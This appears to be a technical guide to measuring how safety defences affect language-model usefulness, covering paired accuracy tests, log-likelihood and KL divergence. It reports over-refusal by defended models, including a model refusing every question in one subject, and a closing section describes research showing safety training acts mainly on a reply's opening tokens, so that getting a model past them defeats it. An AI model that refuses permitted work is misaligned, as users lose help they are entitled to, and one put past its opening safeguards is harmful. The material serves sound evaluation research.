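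Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact, one-sided version of the test, which tests only whether the model got worse. If drops and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least 40 drops among 70 changes would be about 0.14. The split would have to reach 43 drops and 27 gains, a loss of 1.6 points, for this probability to fall below the conventional 5%.

With enough questions, the same test can detect much smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model that stored part of its working memory with fewer bits. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, and the one-sided test gave p = 0.025.

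### Wrong, refused or unparsable

A failure on an accuracy test can reflect lost skill (a wrong answer), over-refusal (a refusal) or broken format (a reply that the parser couldn't read). Suppose the developer sorts the 70 flips by how the failing model failed:

| Type of failure | Drops | Gains | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 18 | 27 | +9 |
| Refusal | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| Unparsable | 6 | 3 | −3 |
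| Total | 40 | 30 | −10 |

These results show no sign that the defended model knows less. It correctly answered 27 questions that the undefended model got wrong, and wrongly answered 18 that the undefended model got right, a difference that could easily be luck. But it also refused 16 questions that the undefended model got right, and the reverse never happened. If refusals were as likely to disappear as to appear, a 16 to 0 split would be about as unlikely as 16 coin tosses all landing the same way (p ≈ 0.00003). This is strong evidence of over-refusal, even though the overall comparison gave p = 0.23. In that comparison, the other changes partly cancelled the effect of the refusals and added noise. More skills training would be a poor remedy, since the problem is what the model refuses to answer.

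When sorting failures, it makes sense to look for refusals before running the parser, because a refusal usually contains no readable answer and would otherwise be counted as a formatting error. A reply that apologises and then answers correctly should count as correct on an accuracy test.

Someone should also read a sample of the unparsable replies. Singh changed only the filter that extracts answers from one model's replies to GSM8K questions, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. An error that large would hide the effect of most defences.

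### Showing that a loss is small

With p at 0.23, the data are compatible with no loss of accuracy, but the interval reaches down to −2.6 points, so they are also compatible with a loss that many users would mind. The developer therefore can't conclude that the defence "did not reduce accuracy". Singh warns against treating a failure to find a difference as equivalence, since a small enough test can't detect one.

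To show that the defence preserved accuracy, the developer must set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) then requires the whole 95% interval to lie above minus the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the interval in the example does not lie entirely above −2. The developer has therefore shown neither that the defence lowered accuracy nor that any loss is under 2 points.

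*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which also uses a 2-point margin, states the same rule as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The example also fails at the more lenient one-sided 5% level, where the lower limit is −2.4, still below −2.

A loss can also be real but acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solve the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, and one that wide would be hard to defend for a safety fine-tune.

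If people can't agree on a margin, the developer can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of score. In the example, that margin is 2.4 points at the one-sided 5% level. Readers can then decide whether a loss of nearly that size would be acceptable.

Developers of compressed models seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and in no case had the developers declared a numerical margin in advance. They also hadn't released the question-by-question results behind these claims, so outsiders couldn't run a paired analysis. Singh doesn't conclude that the claims were false. Most of the 11 claims published with enough detail to assess appear to rest on enough questions for a 2-point margin.

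### How many questions are enough?

The developer can work out how many questions the test needs before running it. If the defence causes no true loss, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of answers that flip and *n* is the number of questions.

To exclude a loss of *m* at the one-sided 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors above −*m*. Luck will sometimes push the measured difference below zero, but 80% of the time it will be no lower than −0.842 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success, if *m* equals 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Rearranging gives:

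*n* = 6.18 × *f*/*m*²

If 7% of answers flip and the margin is 1 point, *n* is 6.18 × 0.07/0.01², or about 4,300 questions. The table gives *n* for other cases, again assuming no true loss.

| Answers that flip | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,500 | 620 | 270 |
| 7% | 4,300 | 1,080 | 480 |
| 14% | 8,700 | 2,160 | 960 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, while doubling the flip rate doubles it. Singh found that compressed models had a median flip rate of 14% on MMLU and 7.7% on GSM8K. A defence could well have a different flip rate, so it is better to measure the rate in a small pilot.

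These numbers are minimums, because a defence may cause a small true loss. If it lowers accuracy by half a point and the margin is 1 point, the test has to detect a gap of only half a point, which takes about 17,000 questions instead of 4,300. Some developers also want to rule out an improvement as large as the margin, to show that accuracy hasn't changed in either direction. Singh uses the same formula for this and gives its power as 80%. But each of the two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time, so both succeed only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 6,000 questions instead of 4,300.

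The invented test, with 1,000 questions, was only a little too small for a 2-point margin. If there were no true loss, it would have had about a 77% chance of showing that any loss was below 2 points. If the true loss were 1 point, showing this would again take about 4,300 questions.

Many tests are too small for a margin this tight. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. At a 7% flip rate, the smallest loss it could exclude is about 5 points. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kübler and colleagues measured flip rates between 15% and 21% on it for two compressed models. At those rates, the smallest loss it could exclude is about 1 point.

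When more questions aren't available, the developer can sample several answers to each existing question. A model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and averaging over attempts removes much of that noise. In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a 13.2-point difference between two models. With ten answers to each question, it has the same chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference.

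In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a difference had to reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Another way to save computing time is to remove questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer all of MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness. On 5,604 questions it was either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving those out almost halved the test, and the remaining questions contained 86–89% of the flips in two compressed models.

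This works less well for a defence, because a defended model might start refusing questions that the undefended model always gets right, and removing those questions could hide the most important losses. Removing only the questions that the undefended model always gets wrong is safer, but it would hide any gains on those questions, and the score would no longer be comparable with published ones.

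### What the interval leaves out

The 95% interval treats both models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs described earlier.

The variation between training runs can be minor or very large. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) repeated a light fine-tune of two Qwen3 models three times, and accuracy on general knowledge, mathematics and programming varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation was much larger, about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error implied by its 1,000-question test. The variation also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), five training seeds gave a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, and under 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger test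 of whether two questions mean the same thing.

None of these fine-tunes was a defence, but there is little reason to expect safety training to be more stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured harmfulness rather than utility. In its most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five fine-tunes that differed only in random seed.

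In the example, a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs would widen the interval from [−2.6, +0.6] to roughly [−3.3, +1.3]. This slightly overstates the widening, because the flips already include some of the variation between runs. Asking more questions wouldn't narrow the interval much, because only more training runs can reduce the uncertainty from that variation.

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. People who download a particular defended model are using the result of one run, so the ordinary confidence interval is enough for them. A researcher who claims that a *method* of safety training preserves accuracy is also predicting how future runs will turn out, and needs more than one run to support that prediction.

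The interval can also be too narrow when questions come in groups. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the test contains less independent information than 9,622 unrelated questions would. Allowing for this tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A home-made test of harmless biology could have the same problem if its author wrote ten variants of each question. The remedy is to treat each group as the unit when calculating the standard error.

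### Averages over several tests

An average over several tests can hide a large loss on one of them, as the unlearning results showed for the subjects within MMLU. Pooling all the questions can hide it even more. Suppose a defended model loses 10 points on a 200-question test of harmless virology and nothing on a general test with 12,000 questions. It answers 20 fewer questions correctly out of 12,200, so the pooled accuracy falls by less than 0.2 points.

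Kübler and colleagues compare several ways to combine results from different benchmarks. The pooled test applies McNemar's test to all the flips together, and works best when the loss is spread across many benchmarks. Their "max drop" test looks for a loss concentrated in one benchmark. For each benchmark, it calculates how many standard errors the share of drops among the flips lies above one half, and picks the largest value. It then repeats this many times with simulated coin tosses in place of the flips, to estimate how often the largest value would be that high by chance. This corrects for picking the worst of several benchmarks.

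For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compressed to 8-bit weights lost only 0.1 points over the whole set of benchmarks, and the pooled test did not detect a loss (p = 0.21). The max drop test gave p = 0.014, which suggests a real loss on at least one benchmark. Max drop is probably the better choice for a defence that is likely to damage one subject more than others, as long as the developer has included a benchmark for that subject.

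Neither test can establish that accuracy was preserved. That requires the defended model to stay within the margin on each test separately. If the defence does no damage and the model has an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it has only about a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that chance to 80% with a 1-point margin and 7% flips would take about 7,900 questions per test instead of 4,300. With a 2-point margin, it would take about 2,000 per test.

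## What does log-likelihood show that accuracy misses?

Suppose the two models assign these probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice question:

| Option | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Best wrong option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third option | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Fourth option | 0.075 | 0.15 |

Both models choose the correct option, so accuracy doesn't change. But the log-likelihood of the correct option falls from ln 0.55 = −0.60 to ln 0.40 = −0.92, a drop of 0.32 nats. The correct option's lead over the best wrong one also shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10, so a little more damage could change the answer.

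### Perplexity and bits per byte

The log-likelihood of a longer text is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each given the text before it. Suppose the correct answer to a dosage question is "300 mg". The tokenizer splits this into the tokens "300" and " mg", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The log-likelihood of the answer is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 = −0.92 nats.

The loss per token is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, or 0.46 nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss per token, here 1.58. A model that assigned equal probability to *k* tokens at every step, and none to the rest, would have a perplexity of *k*. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. Dividing 0.92 nats by ln 2 gives about 1.32 bits, and "300 mg" takes up 6 bytes, so the result is 0.22.

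Suppose a second model gives the whole answer the same probability, but its tokenizer splits the answer into three tokens. Its loss per token is 0.31 nats and its perplexity is 1.36, even though it predicts the answer no better. Bits per byte is still 0.22. This is why *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text, uses bits per byte when models have different vocabularies. The total log-likelihood of the same text is also comparable across these models. Published perplexities need extra care because some are calculated per word, as in the textbook definition in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), rather than per token.

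A safety fine-tune normally doesn't change the tokenizer, so any of these measures can compare a defended model with its undefended version. Bits per byte is needed to compare defences built on different models. Even then, it is better to compare each model's change from its undefended version than the raw scores, since *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) warns that loss may not be comparable between model families for reasons other than the tokenizer.

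Bits per byte doesn't make scores comparable across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. If a sentence is equally predictable to a model in both languages, Khmer gets the lower score because the same number of bits is divided by more bytes. A loss caused by a defence would look smaller in Khmer for the same reason. For translated test sets, the total change per sentence is a fairer comparison.

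### Why fewer questions are enough

A continuous score such as log-likelihood can show a small loss on every question, including easy ones where accuracy would not change. For example, the probability of the correct answer might fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

The formula for the number of questions needed to detect a loss of accuracy also works for log-likelihood. The variance of the change per question, *s*², replaces the share of answers that flip:

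*n* = 6.18 × *s*²/*m*²

As an invented example, suppose a defence lowers the log-likelihood of correct answers by 0.05 nats on average, and the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. Having an 80% chance of detecting this loss requires about 620 questions (6.18 × 0.5²/0.05²). If the same defence lowers accuracy by half a percentage point and 7% of answers switch between right and wrong, having the same chance of detecting the accuracy loss requires about 17,000 questions. Log-likelihood's advantage shrinks if its changes vary more between questions.

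A few extreme changes can also dominate the average. If the probability of the correct answer to a question falls from 0.9 to 0.0001, its log-likelihood falls by 9.1 nats. One such question in every hundred lowers the average by 0.09 nats, more than the whole loss in the example. The distribution of the changes can show whether the model has become slightly worse at everything or much worse on a few questions.

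Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the advantage of a continuous score on real tests. They divided the spread of scores across different models by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single training run. A higher ratio means that real differences stand out more clearly. For models with a billion parameters, they compared each test's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer:

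| Test | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Average score over 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 |

They also checked whether the scores of small models predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Using bits per byte raised the rate of correct predictions from 46% to 77% on GSM8K, but barely changed it on PIQA (73.3% against 72.7%). These results are all from pretraining, and the gains were largest on tasks that the small models could barely do, so bits per byte would probably help less with a chat model that already solves most of GSM8K.

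Log-likelihood is more sensitive than accuracy partly because it ignores the wrong options. In the opening example, the correct option lost 0.15 of probability to the third and fourth options. If all of it had gone to the best wrong option, that option would have reached 0.45 and the answer would have been wrong, but the log-likelihood of the correct option would have fallen by the same 0.32 nats.

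In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of pretrained models and measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing power used in training. On a school science test, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% when the score was the correct option's probability divided by the total for all the listed options, and it fell further when answers were scored only as right or wrong. Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate a lot between models.

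Log-likelihood can't replace accuracy. Users care whether the model picks the right answer, and the probability of the correct option guarantees that the model will pick it only when that probability is above one half.

An average log-likelihood can also hide changes that cancel out. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and another's rises from 0.25 to 0.5, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that compression changed the log-likelihoods of individual tokens in Wikipedia text roughly symmetrically, which is one reason perplexity is poor at ranking nearly intact models. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) avoids the cancellation by averaging the absolute change in bits per byte on correct answers, but the resulting metric measures distance rather than capability.

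### When log-likelihood falls without a loss of skill

In the simplest case, log-likelihood falls because the defended model opens its answer differently. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris", and the undefended model gives that word a probability of 0.9. The defended model now answers in full sentences, so it gives 0.85 to "The" and 0.1 to "Paris". Log-likelihood falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, although the defended model can still name the capital of France. A change of format has the same effect, for example if the defended model now writes "300 milligrams" and the reference is "300 mg".

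A change in confidence is harder to spot. Suppose each question on a test has two options. The undefended model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. The defended model makes the same choices but gives them a probability of 0.95. The average log-likelihood falls from −0.61 to −0.93, because the defended model assigns only 0.05 to the correct option whenever it is wrong. This is again a loss of 0.32 nats, even though the model ranks the options as well as before.

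Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found this kind of overconfidence in four models whose developers had trained them on human preferences. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 to 20 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. They chose models with notably poor calibration, so the typical gap may be smaller. The official Llama 3.1 8B model, for example, was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

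Testing on raw web text causes a different problem, because a model can score worse after being trained into a useful assistant. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models with chat versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. The chat versions had higher (worse) perplexity on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news.

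The chat versions also predicted human-written chat data less well, so the problem isn't limited to web pages. Confidence and style don't fully explain it either, because the chat versions still lagged after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on the test domains, and they also did worse in a test that looked only at how highly a model ranked the true next word. The chat versions do seem to have lost some ability to predict text, but few people use a chat model for that. The undefended model is usually a chat model too, which makes the comparison fairer, but a higher perplexity on web text would still be weak evidence of whether the defence made the model less helpful.

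Reference answers can favour one model too. If another model wrote them, log-likelihood partly measures how closely each tested model matches that model's style. A defence trained on replies from the same source could then appear to improve skill. If the undefended model wrote them, the defended model can't score higher on average, because no model predicts the undefended model's samples better than the undefended model does. The expected shortfall is the KL divergence between the two. Short factual answers leave less room for style. Where several answers are acceptable, *Domain Mixture Design* scores each one and averages the results.

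### Scoring the options or grading the answer

There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice test from probabilities. One compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of the reply. The other adds up the log-likelihood of each option's full text. This tends to give long options lower scores, because every extra token lowers the total. Many tests therefore divide the total by the option's length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) instead uses options with equal numbers of tokens.

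According to *Look at the Text* (2024), scoring options by probability made sense for early pretrained models because they followed instructions too poorly to give a readable answer. Chat models can write an answer, and it often differs from the one with the highest first-token probability. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. For Mixtral 8x7B, a stronger model, the two methods disagreed on only 9.0% of questions, and accuracy differed by 0.4 points.

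The Llama model also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. First-token scoring still assigned a letter to each answer, so it did not register the refusals. Option scoring can therefore understate a defended model's skill if the model now opens with a sentence, or overstate its usefulness if it now refuses to answer.

Log-likelihood is harder to interpret for models that reason before they answer. Scoring the options straight after the question measures what the model would guess without reasoning. If the developer scores them after the model finishes reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1, so the score shows little more than whether the answer was right. Giving both models the same written reasoning tests only the step from reasoning to answer, and favours whichever model is more used to that style of reasoning.

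For these models, it is better to sample several complete replies and record the share that are correct. If the undefended model gets a question right in 14 of 16 attempts and the defended model in 10, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.63, even though a majority vote would be correct both times. This method keeps much of the advantage of a continuous score and includes refusals, but it takes far more computing time than reading off one probability.

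### Making the comparison fairer

The first correction is to score only the answer. If a question has 100 tokens and the answer has one, averaging over all of them reduces a loss of 0.32 nats on the answer to about 0.003 nats per token. The measured change would also depend on how well each model predicts the question, which the user has already written.

The developer can remove the effect of a new opening by placing the same words, such as "The answer is", before the answer in both prompts, or by dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options. Suppose the defended model now gives half its probability to "The" and halves the probability of every letter. The raw log-likelihood falls by 0.69 nats, but the correct option's share of the total doesn't change. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that this share is noisier than the raw log-likelihood, so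 both are worth reporting. Both methods can hide refusals, which the developer has to count separately in generated replies.

Temperature scaling can correct for a change in confidence. It divides a model's raw scores by a fitted number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In the two-option example, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the defended model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 and removes the entire loss.

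The developer should choose the temperature that gives each model its highest log-likelihood on a separate set of questions, then compare the models on the test questions. Correcting only the defended model would give it an unfair advantage, since the undefended model may be overconfident too. The separate questions should resemble the test questions, because the correction may work less well on a different kind of question. Xiao and colleagues, who chose temperatures to minimise calibration error rather than to maximise log-likelihood, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to between 6 and 11 points on questions similar to those used for fitting. On a different test, the correction worked less well for some models, and the gap for OLMo 2 fell only from 13.3 to 11.6 points.

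In the opening example, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the defended model's probabilities into about 0.54, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.08, almost the same as the undefended model's. The correction needs many questions because this one can't show whether the model became less confident in general or lost knowledge of this subject. Lower confidence in general is more likely if 0.5 is also the best temperature on the separate questions. If the best temperature there is close to 1, the loss remains after correction, and missing knowledge becomes more plausible.

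The uncorrected result still belongs in the report. A hospital that passes a case to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 0.9 would be worse off with an overconfident model, even if the model gave the same answers.

Researchers should report the change in log-likelihood for each domain, because an overall figure can hide a loss in one subject, just as pooled accuracy can. *Paloma* notes that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte.

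### Reading accuracy and log-likelihood together

The table assumes the developer has graded generated answers for accuracy and applied these corrections to log-likelihood. "Holds" means the test has ruled out a loss larger than the non-inferiority margin. If the test shows neither a fall nor a hold, the result is undecided.

| | Log-likelihood holds | Log-likelihood falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy holds** | No material loss on these questions | Possible early loss of skill |
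| **Accuracy falls** | Probably refusals or broken format | Probably lost skill |

If log-likelihood falls but accuracy doesn't, the developer should find the domains where it fell most and test the model on harder questions in them. A smaller lead for the correct answer is more likely to cause mistakes on those questions. If accuracy holds there too, the drop in log-likelihood may have little practical importance, or the corrections may have missed a change of style.

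If accuracy falls but log-likelihood doesn't, reading the failed replies should show whether the model refused, used the wrong format or gave a wrong answer. The model can answer wrongly even when the correct option's probability stays the same, because probability can move from unlikely options to the best wrong one. A long answer can also go wrong in a step that scoring the final answer doesn't test.

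When accuracy and log-likelihood both fall, the model has most likely lost skill, but a strong tendency to refuse can also lower both. Supplying the opening words of an answer helps distinguish these causes. If log-likelihood recovers once the model is past the point where it would have refused, the model probably still has the knowledge.

When both hold, long replies and subjects outside the test still need checking.

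## How is the KL divergence between two models measured?

Unlike log-likelihood, KL divergence takes account of every token that could have come next. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the two models give them these probabilities at the start of a reply:

| Token | Undefended (*p*) | Defended (*q*) | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.236 |
| Here | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
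| Sorry | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |

The KL divergence is the sum of the last column:

KL(undefended ‖ defended) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) = 0.126 nats

The term for a single token can be negative, as it is for "Sorry", but the sum over all tokens can't be. Swapping the models changes the result to 0.161 nats, so unlike an ordinary distance, KL depends on the order of the models.

### From one token to a whole response

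The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, because log probabilities add up over a text. The expected value of this sum over responses sampled from the undefended model equals the expected total of the per-token KL values along those responses.

For example, suppose replies are two tokens long, and the KL at the second position is 0.05 nats after "Sure", 0.10 after "Here" and 0.40 after "Sorry". The undefended model opens with these words 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.095 nats. Adding the 0.126 nats from the first position gives a KL of about 0.22 nats for the whole reply. If the defended model had written the first token instead, the second position would have contributed 0.165 nats.

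Real models have far too many possible responses to add up. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that researchers have to estimate the total from a sample of responses.

KL is also closely related to the loss. Let *y* be a response sampled from the undefended model. For every such response:

−ln *q*(*y*) = −ln *p*(*y*) + ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

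Averaging each term over many responses gives:

defended model's loss = undefended model's entropy + KL(undefended ‖ defended)

Entropy is the undefended model's average loss on its own samples, and measures how unpredictable they are. In the three-token example, the defended model's loss on these samples is 0.93 nats, of which 0.80 is entropy and 0.13 is KL. The loss alone therefore doesn't measure how much the models differ, so a developer has to subtract the undefended model's loss on the same samples.

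This identity holds only for text that the undefended model samples from its unaltered probabilities. On human-written text, the defended model might have the lower loss. The difference would then be negative, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

### Choices that change the number

The same two models can produce very different KL figures, so a report needs to say how it calculated them.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a behaviour appears or disappears. Suppose someone asks how to stop a Python process, and the undefended model refuses with probability 0.001 while the defended model refuses with probability 0.5. If we treat helping and refusing as the only two outcomes, the KL is 0.69 nats with the undefended model first and 2.76 with the defended model first. If instead the undefended model asks a clarifying question half the time and the defended model does so once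 in a thousand, the two figures swap. The KL therefore penalises lost behaviour more heavily when the undefended model comes first, and new behaviour more heavily when the defended model does.

The direction of KL divergence can also change how a developer would try to reduce the difference. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) adjusted the sampling temperature of compressed models to bring their probabilities closer to the originals'. At positions where compression had changed the most probable token, minimising KL called for a higher temperature with the original model first and a lower one with the compressed model first. For a defence, it is natural to put the undefended model first, since utility cost is about what users have lost. But over-refusal is new behaviour, so both directions are worth reporting on benign prompts.

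KL divergence can be reported per response or per token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens. The per-token average also depends on how responses of different lengths are weighted. Suppose a 10-token response has 1 nat per token and a 990-token response has 0.01. Dividing the total by all 1,000 tokens gives about 0.02 nats, while averaging the two responses' averages gives about 0.5. Either way, prompt tokens shouldn't count, as with log-likelihood.

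The choice of text affects the measured KL divergence because each model's probabilities depend on the preceding words. Only text sampled from the first model, P in KL(P‖Q), gives an estimate of the KL between whole responses. On a web page, the average per-token KL measures how much the models' predictions differ on that page, but they might differ more or less on their own replies.

Some measurements cover only the most probable tokens. *SH_q* (Helcig, Killian and Alistarh, 2026) did this when choosing settings for compressed models, but used the full vocabulary for its final results. It kept the 128 tokens with the highest probability under the original model and merged the rest into one bucket. Merging tokens can lower the KL but never raise it. In the three-token example, merging "Here" and "Sorry" lowers it from 0.126 to 0.082.

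This shortcut can hide much of a new refusal. Suppose the undefended model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.0001, which puts it outside the top 128 and in a bucket with a total probability of 0.01. The defended model raises "Sorry" to 0.5 and scales all other tokens down by the same factor. KL(defended ‖ undefended) is then 3.9 nats over the full vocabulary but only 1.6 with the bucket. Keeping the defended model's most probable tokens as well would restore the full 3.9 nats in this example.

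Sampling settings change the probabilities too. At a temperature of 0.5, the KL in the three-token example rises from 0.126 to 0.219. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. It can make the KL infinite, because one model may discard a token that the other keeps. Athmaram and colleagues avoid this by mixing a uniform distribution into each model's probabilities with a weight of 0.0001.

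The result then depends on the weight chosen. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token that has a probability of 0.3 in the first model and is discarded from the second adds about 6 nats, or 7.4 if the weight is a hundred times smaller. Using a temperature of 1 and discarding no tokens is the simplest choice, and the only one for which the loss identity holds without adjusting both models' probabilities.

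### The measurement, step by step

If each model wrote its own reply, the two texts would soon differ, and there would be no shared positions at which to compare probabilities. Teacher forcing solves this by scoring both models on the same fixed text. To measure the KL with the undefended model first:

1. Sample a response from the undefended model for each prompt, at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded. Save the exact tokens, since converting text back into tokens can split it differently.
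2. Join each prompt to its response, using the same chat template for both models.
3. Run the undefended model over the joined text. Its prediction at each position depends only on earlier tokens, so a single pass gives its probabilities at every position.
4. Run the defended model over the same tokens.
5. Match each prediction to the token it predicts. The prediction for the first response token comes from the last prompt token. A mistake here can drop the first response token, which is where a refusal usually starts.
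6. Calculate the KL over the full vocabulary at each response position, leaving out the prompt and any padding.
7. Add up the values for each response and average the totals over all responses. Keep the values for each position as well.

To calculate the KL divergence with the defended model first, the developer repeats the procedure on responses sampled from the defended model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 500,000 positions, each model produces 75 billion probabilities, which take up 300 GB at four bytes each. It is easier to calculate the KL in small batches and keep only the results.

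Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so error bars should be calculated with each response as one observation. Helcig and colleagues did the equivalent for web text, measuring KL on 500,000 tokens divided into 245 passages and resampling the passages 10,000 times to get 95% intervals. They also state the direction of the KL divergence, the vocabulary and the numerical precision, so others can repeat the measurement. Neither model generated the text they used, which is reasonable for comparing compressed models on a common standard but wouldn't show how a defended model's replies differ.

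It also helps to compare the undefended model with itself, because the way a model is run can affect the measured KL. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran one model in two ways: over the whole text at once, and with the stored intermediate results that software uses when it generates a reply. The KL between the two runs was about 0.001 nats per token in bfloat16 and about 0.00002 in float16, both 16-bit number formats. Running the undefended model one way and the defended model the other would add this difference to the result.

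### Why benign and harmful prompts need separate figures

A large KL on harmful prompts may be what the developer wanted, so KL should be reported separately for benign and harmful prompts. Suppose 90% of the test prompts are benign and 10% are harmful. One defence has a KL of 0.5 nats per response on the benign prompts and 20 on the harmful ones. Another has 2.5 on the benign prompts and 2 on the harmful ones. Both average 2.45 nats, although the first defence changes benign replies much less. Harmless prompts that look dangerous should have a third figure, because over-refusal is most likely there.

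Harmful prompts can still show where safety training acts within a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained base models on 330 harmful requests. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each request, then measured the KL at every token of these answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

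They conclude that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, and another of their experiments supports this. When they made the raw Llama 2 model start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. But the raw models had no chat training, so some of the early divergence probably comes from learning to write like an assistant. Lin and colleagues also found the largest differences near the start of replies, in a study that was not limited to harmful requests.

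Later in these answers, the text already contains help with the harmful request. KL is low there because the chat model's predictions are close to those of a model that would continue helping, so it is not evidence that the models have kept their usefulness. Qi and colleagues treat this as a safety weakness, because an attacker only has to get the model past its opening words.

An average over a long reply can hide a large change in the first few tokens. If the KL is 3 nats at each of the first three tokens and 0.01 at each of the next 297, the average is only 0.04 nats per token. A plot of KL by token position would show the change.

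Two later papers use such plots to study how ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on telecommunications data and tested them on harmful requests about mobile networks. When they compared the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models with the raw pretrained model, the KL was high over the first few tokens and then fell quickly. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in chat models without further fine-tuning, so the plot doesn't show what the telecommunications data changed, although *SafeCOMM* describes it as proof that the fine-tuning damaged safety. The rise in harmful replies that Djuhera and colleagues measured directly is much better evidence of that damage.

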